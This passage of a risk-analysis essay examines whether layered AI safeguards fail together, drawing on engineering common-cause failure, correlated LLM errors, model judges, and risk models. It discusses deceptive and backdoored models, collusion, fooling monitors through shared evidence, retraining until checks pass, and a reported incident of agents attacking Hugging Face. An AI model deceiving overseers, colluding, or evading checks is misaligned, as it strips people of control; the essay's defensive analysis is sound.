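The programmers in the experiment were students, most with less than a year of outside experience, and none of the programs was much longer than a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other applications. They take it to show that N-version programming is less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. But their most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others, and they cite a finding of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

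Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that further experiments can't establish independence where it matters most. If two programs fail together once in a billion runs, engineers need about ten billion runs to see ten joint failures. Butler and Finelli also consider the arguments for simply assuming independence too weak.

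### When a chemical plant may count a layer

Chemical engineers use a calculation called layers of protection analysis. An analyst estimates the frequency of an event that could start an accident, multiplies it by the chance that each protective layer fails, and compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. A layer counts only if it works independently of that event and of every other layer in the calculation, and if someone can check that it works.

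Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level gauge on a petrol tank sticks once every ten years while the tank is filling. An operator who watches the gauge misses the problem one time in ten, an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic cut-off fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying these together gives one overflow every 100,000 years. But if the operator and the alarm both rely on the stuck gauge, both will fail whenever it sticks. The tank will then overflow once every 1,000 years, provided the cut-off has its own sensor.

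In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. According to UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, the official recommendations included an automatic system to prevent overfilling that is "physically and electrically separate and independent" from the tank's gauging system. A task group from industry and government proposed layers of protection analysis as a shared method for deciding how reliable such systems had to be. Companies had until June 2007 to complete their assessments.

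UKOPA reports that regulators found some fundamental errors when they checked a sample of these assessments. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written for the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, examined the companies' work. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *The "original" LOPA*, a French engineering reference, lists that report's warnings, the first of which is about whether the data behind the failure rates were representative. Reviewers of the fuel industry's analyses also found that companies inconsistently treated links between the events that start an accident and the layers meant to stop it.

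These companies were analysing a familiar accident with only a few physical devices and human checks to consider, and their method requires those safeguards to be independent. Analysts of AI risk have far less experience to draw on, so they need separate evidence for any claim that several safeguards are independent.

### Independence and diversity in nuclear power

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the requirements that nuclear engineers have developed for defence in depth. An expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency sets out five levels of defence. The early levels keep a reactor operating normally, later ones prevent damage to its core, and the last ones limit the harm from an accident.

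Three principles apply to the layers. Redundancy means having backups. Independence means that one event must not overcome several layers. Diversity means that the layers have different designs, so that an unknown defect doesn't affect them all. For example, a plant might buy equipment from different manufacturers, or use both steam-driven and motor-driven pumps. Redundancy alone reduces only the second term in the beta-factor formula, while independence and diversity can lower β.

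The 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shows how diverse layers can share a weakness. The plant could get power from external lines, emergency generators or batteries, which are very different technologies. It lost the external lines, the generators and several of the batteries. Ee and colleagues attribute all of these losses to the tsunami, although the earthquake that caused the tsunami had already cut off the external supply. Either way, one natural event disrupted all three sources. Water could reach both the generators and the batteries, so waterproofing some of this equipment or moving it to higher ground would have helped more than adding another generator in the same place.

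An accident with a nuclear weapon came even closer to defeating every safety layer. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, so only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion.

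Suppose an analyst had given each of the four mechanisms a one in a hundred chance of failing in an accident. If the failures were independent, all four would fail once in a hundred million accidents. But in an accident that defeats three of them, the chance that all four fail is one in a hundred. Those estimates might have been accurate under ordinary conditions, but the mechanisms mattered most when an aircraft was falling apart. AI safeguards also need to be tested under the conditions where they matter most, since alignment methods that work separately in ordinary use may all fail on a model that is deliberately deceiving its developers.

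### How engineers lower β, and what it costs

Engineers lower β by physically separating layers, giving them different power supplies and sensors, and building them to different designs. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures or make them rarer, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ.

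Lowering β, the share of each layer's failures that come from a common cause, can be a much better use of money than adding another layer. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and β is 10%, all three fail together 1.07% of the time. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind lowers this to 1.01%, while keeping three layers and halving β lowers it to 0.59%.

A less reliable layer can also be the better choice, so always picking the filter with the best test score can be a mistake. Suppose a company has a filter that misses 10% of dangerous requests and can add either a similar filter or a cruder one that misses 20%. If half of the two similar filters' failures have a shared cause, together they miss 5.25% of dangerous requests. Adding the cruder filter instead reduces this to 2%, if its failures really are independent of the first filter's.

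Diversity is expensive, however, because writing *N* versions of a program costs about *N* times as much as writing one. This is partly why N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical fields. The Shape of Code reports that language models have greatly reduced this cost and that people are experimenting with many versions again. But versions written by a single model may well share mistakes, which would make the extra versions less valuable.

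Some designs also maintain safety by interrupting operation. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 disconnected its automatic control of the slats and flaps if two programs disagreed for too long, because the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. This approach works only where stopping is safe, and every false alarm stops a train or disconnects a system that was working.

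Another option is a much simpler guard that checks what the main system does and blocks anything outside safe limits. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend this when a result is hard to produce but easier to check. Engineers can examine a simple guard more thoroughly than a second complex system. But each addition can fail in new ways. A fire suppression system, for instance, brings its own hazards. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because it adds parts that can fail.

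Even after taking these measures, engineers may not know how far they have lowered β. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but write that it is very difficult to say by how much. The nuclear industry has published guidance on common causes since 1975 and can estimate their frequency from records of equipment failures. No comparable record exists for layers that have rarely or never faced the event they are supposed to stop.

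Without such a record, an analyst can work backwards from the target. Suppose a plan requires that all its layers fail together less than 0.5% of the time, and each layer fails 10% of the time. Then β, the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that disables all the others, has to be below 5%, however many layers the plan includes. If nobody can give a good reason to believe that it is, the plan needs a different kind of layer or a less ambitious target.

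## Whether AI safety measures fail separately

To justify a low β, an analyst has to know what would make each safeguard fail and whether the same thing would defeat the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this for seven techniques for making AI systems do what people intend. They knew of no earlier work dedicated to the question. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, an AI safety conference. Dung and Mai rely on argument, but other researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

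### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai chose techniques that try to make a model safe through its training or design:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. AI companies already do this routinely.
- AI feedback: another AI system gives the ratings, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
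- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
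- Scientist AI: a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions, but would not pursue goals of its own.

They then listed seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Developers may not accept the expense or lost performance that safety requires. AI may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals. Several AI systems may collude against the people overseeing them. Narrow training may cause broad misbehaviour, as when models trained to write insecure code behaved badly in unrelated areas. Judging a piece of work may be hardly any easier than doing it. Finally, a model may behave well in training but not in new situations.

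The table shows which techniques they consider vulnerable to each condition.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Broad misbehaviour | Work that is hard to judge | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
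| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai filled in each cell by reasoning from the research literature. For example, they judged that human feedback is safe from collusion because the ratings come straight from people, and no small group has much influence over them. With AI feedback, the system giving the ratings could collude with the system being rated. Dung and Mai left the cost of debate unclear because it requires long exchanges and a human judge, though a small amount of debate might be enough.

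AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are listed as weak under the same six conditions, and human feedback is weak under five of them. These three techniques are also the cheapest to add to the way companies train models today. A company that used all three would not have three independent layers of protection, because any one of the five shared conditions could weaken them all.

Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only weakness they share is new situations. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI has only one definite weakness, its cost, and iterated amplification has two. Cost limits coverage, because developers may never adopt an expensive technique, while the other weaknesses limit a technique's effect once developers have adopted it. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less competitive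 pressure, may be better placed to pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification.

Some of the table's entries conflict with the accompanying discussion. According to the table, iterated amplification is not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai warn in the discussion that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Correcting those two cells would raise the method's number of weaknesses from two to four. For Scientist AI, capability jumps are marked as unclear in the table but described as a failure mode in the discussion. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and other experts might well fill in the cells differently.

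A bigger limitation of a wedge analysis is that the cells contain no probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models learn to deceive early in training. If they do, each of three techniques fails half the time, and otherwise each fails 5% of the time. Apart from this shared condition, the failures are independent. All three then fail together 1.3% of the time, about 15 times as often as they would if they were fully independent. If deception instead always defeated all three, they would fail together 10% of the time, but the table would look the same.

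Dung and Mai's analysis also leaves out most of the measures a portfolio might contain, including monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls. They consider these promising additions because these measures differ so much from the seven techniques. Deception early in training might undermine several training techniques at once, but it has no obvious effect on a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

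### How often models make the same mistake

Several of these techniques, and many monitoring schemes, use one AI model to supervise another because people can't read everything that models produce. This supervision works only to the extent that the supervisor doesn't share the other model's mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 language models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

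Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying architecture, agreed on their mistakes more often. Pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Buying models from two suppliers therefore does not guarantee that the models will make different mistakes.

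Raw agreement can mislead, because two very accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and they are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Researchers correct for this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so that independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. If the two models in the example were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.5.

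Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a refined version of this measure that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, β will rise as models improve, much as it rises when maintenance removes a pump's individual faults but leaves those it shares with other pumps.

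Unrelated models might make the same mistake because some wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of questions and still found more shared mistakes than chance would produce.

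Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to pick models that fail separately. To measure how differently two models write, they compressed the models' responses to open-ended prompts separately and together, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After a correction for how often different characters occur, the pairs that differed most on this measure had a κ of 0.086 on the test questions, about half the 0.167 of the pairs that differed least. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. This is a promising way to choose a second model, but they have not yet tested whether systems built from such pairs are more reliable.

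Models also share errors on questions whose answers nobody could have looked up. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlation is 0.2.

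Taking a vote among models may even be worse than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a question about Colombian law, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so somebody who always knew which model to trust could cut the best model's errors about sixfold, or by 2.6 halvings.

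None of these agreement rates is a value for β, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas β depends on how often both are wrong. The tests also consist mostly of exam questions and forecasts, not attempts to build weapons or evade control. The results do show that an analyst can't assume two models err independently just because they have different names and makers.

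### When one model checks another

The most important measure of a checker is how often it accepts the mistakes the first model actually makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this rate directly. Suppose a checker works out its own answer, accepts the first model's answer if the two match, and is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the first model's mistakes. If they match only a third of the time, as they would by choosing randomly among three wrong options, it accepts 17%.

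This also distorts the scores that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A company that used such a judge to choose its safest model might choose the one whose faults the judge was least able to detect.

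Adding more judges helps less when they tend to accept the same wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a set of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third of which were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Even if each judge accepted half of all wrong answers, at least six of eight independent judges would accept a given wrong answer only 14% of the time.

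A judge from a different model family can help, though the evidence is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. The mixed pair therefore missed 43.3% of the errors instead of 57.3%, a further reduction of 0.4 halvings. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and some of its records lack the original model output.

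*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems checked 300 claims against fixed evidence. In one arrangement, two models proposed findings for and against a claim, a third audited the findings, and a computer program derived the verdict. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more reliable or more independent of those from a model that judged the same claims alone. A small model judging alone was right on 186 claims. Replacing its verdict whenever the audited procedure reached one raised this to 195. The much simpler method of asking the same small model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196.

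The best evidence for diversity comes from tasks closer to real work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares how three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some models were too strict and others too lenient.

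These overlaps are low, but the checkers' errors are still not independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors that either of two checkers makes, and both make equally many, then when one checker is wrong the other is also wrong 28% to 34% of the time. For independent checkers that each err 15% of the time, that figure would be only 15%. On the research tasks, a second checker would then contribute about 1.9 halvings instead of 2.7, which is still substantial and much better than the results on exam questions might suggest.

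Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same information, as the alarm and the operator did with the stuck petrol gauge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes kept the system equally safe but blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% under the best voting rule. In such a case, giving the monitors separate evidence may lower β more than replacing one of the models would.

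### An opponent that looks for the gaps

All of these studies measure mistakes that nobody was trying to cause. A terrorist or a misaligned AI system might look for an approach that gets past every layer, or wait until one layer is out of service. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of layered defences, concedes that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI may be able to break every layer at once. The correlation between the layers' failures would then be close to 1, whatever it had been in earlier tests.

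Even when safety layers fail independently, the danger depends a great deal on what an opponent can learn from failed attempts. Suppose five independent layers each stop 90% of attempts. An opponent who has to beat all five at once, and learns nothing from failure, needs 100,000 attempts on average. An opponent who can find out which layer stopped them, and work on each one separately, needs about ten attempts per layer, or 50 in all.

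The essay's reply is that a misaligned AI would not know exactly which defences people had put in place. This is reasonable, and it gives developers a reason to keep some checks secret. But the argument weakens over time, because researchers publish much of their safety work and models learn from published text. An AI that can make repeated attempts also learns about the defences from the results.

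Anthropic's Sam Bowman gives a different reply in *Putting up Bumpers*. To get past all of the largely independent checks he proposes, an early system of roughly human ability would have to plan harmful acts without leaving any sign in its internal activity or written reasoning, even while testers manipulated both its inputs and its internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many artificial tests. It would have to do this while people not much less capable than the system regularly inspected samples of its work, and one slip might be enough to reveal it.

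In support, Bowman points to a trial at Anthropic in which several different methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. He also writes that researchers had seen essentially no cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is encouraging, but less so than it sounds, because misalignment that got past every test would probably not be among the known cases.

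Some experiments give reason to doubt that safety measures would fail separately. Dung and Mai cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models with a planted backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training could all fail to remove it, even in combination. All three methods adjust a model according to the behaviour that people manage to bring out, so a behaviour that stays hidden can survive them all. The result shows that the three methods can share a weakness, but because the researchers planted the backdoor, it doesn't show that models will develop one unprompted.

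Goel and colleagues mention another pair of safeguards that may not be fully separate. Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge, and unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that someone who talked the model out of refusing would find nothing to extract. But researchers found that unlearning works much like refusal training, so an attack that defeats one may well defeat the other.

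In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Their training did not stop them from attacking, and whatever restrictions OpenAI had placed on them did not keep them from reaching Hugging Face. Two different kinds of protection failed in the same event. That alone doesn't establish a common cause, because an attack like this reaches its target only if both fail. If a company ran agents a million times, and each protection failed independently in one run out of a hundred, both would fail together in about a hundred runs.

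Near misses, in which only one protection fails, would be more informative. In the same example, if the protections failed independently, the training would fail while the restrictions held in about 9,900 runs, and the reverse would happen in about as many. If a company's records showed far fewer near misses per joint failure than this, the two protections would probably share a weakness. Outsiders could make this comparison only if companies logged and published their near misses, because an accident report alone doesn't contain enough information. The attack is evidence against any claim that current agents are too weak to do harm. It is weaker evidence about whether they could evade every check, since people discovered what had happened.

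Bowman proposes a test that would directly measure whether all the checks fail together. A group of researchers who know every check in detail would try to build a misaligned model that passes them all and then carries out a simulated harmful act. Success would show that the checks are inadequate, but Bowman regards a failed attempt as only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers would have left many possible misaligned models unbuilt.

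Retraining a model until it passes the checks could defeat them even without an intelligent opponent. Bowman thinks that with excellent versions of all his checks, developers might be able to retrain a model thousands of times without weakening the checks much, but that with only two or three, a handful of attempts could be too many. Retraining thousands of times seems to require very good checks. Suppose that six independent checks each miss 30% of misaligned models. All six would miss the same model only 0.07% of the time, but if developers trained up to a thousand misaligned models and stopped at the first to pass, the chance of one passing would be about 52%.

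Bowman expects his argument for independence to stop working once AI systems reason much better than people, particularly about AI safety, because they might find ways past the checks that no human tester would think of. That ability would be a common cause of failure across all six checks. If there is a 5% chance that a misaligned system has it, the chance that all six miss the system rises from 0.07% to about 5.1%. So even if Bowman's case for independence is right, it applies only to the years before systems reach that level.

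## Estimating what one measure contributes

The calculation with six checks used an assumed miss rate of 30% for each. Nobody has a measured figure for most AI safety measures, so analysts have to estimate one. Researchers have asked experts to rate measures, asked forecasters for the risk with and without a measure, modelled the steps that lead to harm, and tested safeguards directly. Analysts can convert only some of the resulting numbers into halvings of catastrophic risk.

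### Expert ratings

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures that AI developers could take, and 76 replied. The respondents worked in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated their agreement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on a five-point scale, that each measure would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and weapons or other serious dangers to public health. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for some of the top-rated measures.

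| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how companies test their models | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

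The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and almost two-thirds of them included independent audits.

These percentages measure how many experts agree, which doesn't show how much risk a measure removes. Suppose every expert thinks measure A removes 10% of a risk, while half of them think measure B removes 90% and the other half think it does nothing. A gets 100% agreement and B gets 50%. But on the experts' average estimate, B leaves 55% of the risk and A leaves 90%, so B contributes 0.86 of a halving and A only 0.15.

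Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This makes the measures easier to compare, but the ratings reflect only a measure's effect, not its coverage. The four risks also exclude loss of control, one of the two pathways to catastrophe. People from industry, who may know most about practical obstacles, made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who replied.

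Several of the top-rated measures don't prevent anything by themselves. An incident report lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it, and one expert warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people receiving them. An analyst who credits both the report and the repair that follows it counts the same reduction twice. The ratings are still a sensible way to decide which measures to examine first.

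### Forecasts with and without a measure

A forecaster who estimates the risk both with and without a measure supplies the two numbers that an analyst needs to calculate halvings. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected forecasts of this kind about biological risk. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 skilled generalist forecasters, for the probability that people cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' medians:

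- 0.3% with no condition attached
- 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus
- 0.4% if AI enables this but the most advanced models stay closed and have safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law requires DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders

Reducing the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% is a 68% reduction, or 1.64 halvings. If the model safeguards and the screening contribute equally and act independently, each removes about 43% of the risk that would remain without it.

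The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever help they expected AI to give by then and is not the risk without AI. The distinction affects the estimate because catastrophic AI risk covers only the harm that AI causes. If the probability of people causing such an epidemic without AI is 0.3%, then AI adds 0.95 percentage points and the safeguards reduce that to 0.1, which is 3.25 halvings. If it is 0.1%, AI's part falls from 1.15 points to 0.3, which is 1.94 halvings. The same forecasts are therefore consistent with anything from about 1.6 halvings, if the probability without AI is zero, to about 3.2.

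A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the measure's causal effect. Governments that have made DNA screening compulsory probably take biological risk more seriously in other ways too, and forecasters may have lowered their risk estimates partly for that reason. If so, passing the screening law alone would reduce risk by less than the forecast suggests.

Later events give some reason to doubt the numbers. The experts in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. If the conditional forecast was right, risk estimates should have risen about fivefold. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was still 0.3% (*How Well Did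 Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The surveys were separate, so the later forecasters weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, but an analyst should hesitate to treat either set of numbers as settled.

Other comparisons of risk with and without safety measures cover much broader packages. The panel of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated how much unspecified "pragmatic" efforts would lower each risk by 2030. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI develops at full speed and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40%. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats both figures as scenario inputs, not estimates, and also tries a starting risk of 25%. The cap would depend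 on assessors estimating each company's risk, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

| Package | Risk without it | Risk with it | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic efforts against AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 0.81 |
| Pragmatic efforts against AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Government cap on each company's assessed risk | 75% | About 40% | 0.91 |
| Safeguards on AI models plus DNA screening | 1.25% a year | 0.4% a year | 1.64 |

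In the panel's answers, the risks that started highest tended to fall by the most percentage points. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that those risks may be easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that they had further to fall. Expressing the reductions as halvings accounts for the different starting levels, but the other two explanations remain possible, and work already under way may belong in the baseline.

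### Fault trees

None of these forecasts shows how a measure lowers the risk. Engineers use fault trees to trace that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that an analyst starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Barrett and Baum's model of superintelligence catastrophe is a fault tree.

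A fault tree joins events with gates. Under an AND gate, every event has to happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the others having happened. Under an OR gate, any one event is enough. If two independent events have probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of at least one is

*a* + *b* − *ab*

A minimal cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the accident, but are not enough if any one is removed. Blocking one event blocks that route, but the accident could still happen through another set.

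A small tree with invented numbers shows how this affects a measure. Over ten years, there is a 20% chance that a group seriously attempts a biological attack. The group can get its virus by ordering synthetic DNA, which works 40% of the time, or by another route, such as theft from a laboratory, which works 20% of the time. If it gets the virus, there is a 10% chance of mass death. The chance of getting the virus is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.08, or 52%, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.52 × 0.1, or 1.04%.

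Now governments introduce DNA screening that stops nine in ten dangerous orders. This lowers the chance of getting the virus by the first route from 40% to 4%, which is 3.32 halvings. But the overall chance of getting the virus falls only to 23.2%, because the other route is still open. The risk of catastrophe from misuse falls to 0.46%, which is 1.16 halvings. If loss of control carries a separate risk of 6%, the total risk falls from 6.98% to 6.44%, which is 0.12 of a halving.

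Attackers may also switch routes. If groups that can't order DNA put more effort into theft, and the other route rises from 20% to 30%, screening contributes 0.66 halvings of misuse risk instead of 1.16. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point without numbers. It says that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but advises checking for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before making any claim about total risk.

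The hard part is drawing the right tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that researchers dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values that belong in them, and usually express this uncertainty by discussing several scenarios rather than assigning probabilities. Partly for this reason, their analyses are hard to use in deciding which measures to adopt first. Nobody can be sure of having listed every way that people might lose control of an AI system, and if a branch is missing under an OR gate, every measure on the other branches looks more effective than it is.

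Misuse is easier to model because people are familiar with many of the steps. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides bioterrorism into stages with six parameters, from the number of groups with the resources and intent to the number of deaths in an epidemic. Its evidence comes from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons based on a model's abilities and the conditions of its release, so an analyst can compare, for example, a restricted release with an open release of the same model. The paper uses a different approach for AI that automates AI research.

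### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by highly capable institutions. Each model has the same form:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

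The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as breaking into a network and then running malicious code there. Murray and colleagues first estimate these factors for attackers with little or no help from AI, then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems. Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model produced the estimates by playing the role of five different experts.

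Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. Staff training that lowers the chance of success at one necessary step from 60% to 30% cuts the overall success rate to 2.5% and halves the damage to $50 million. If the groups respond by making 80 attempts a year instead of 50, the damage is $80 million, and the training has reduced it by only 0.32 of a halving.

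The nine risk models measure the danger from AI, not the benefit of safeguards. Murray and colleagues explain that a safeguard could be added as one more multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. They left it out because attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading AI models. This multiplier should apply only to the damage that AI adds, since criminals can still attack without it. Suppose yearly damage is $100 million without AI and $300 million with it. A safeguard that stops three-quarters of attackers from getting access would cut the damage AI adds from $200 million to $50 million, which is two halvings. Total damage would fall from $300 million to $150 million, which is one halving.

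The result depends heavily on how much AI helps attackers, and estimates of this differ widely. For the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together gave a much larger increase in damage for the human experts than for the model, in some cases more than ten times larger. A perfect safeguard removes 90% of the total damage, or 3.32 halvings, if AI multiplies the damage by ten, but only half, or one halving, if AI doubles it.

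Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Another problem for a wedge analysis is that their models estimate average yearly losses in dollars. They acknowledge that rare, extreme events are difficult to estimate this way. Halving the cost of ordinary ransomware would lower the average loss but might not change the probability of a catastrophe.

### Tests of safeguards

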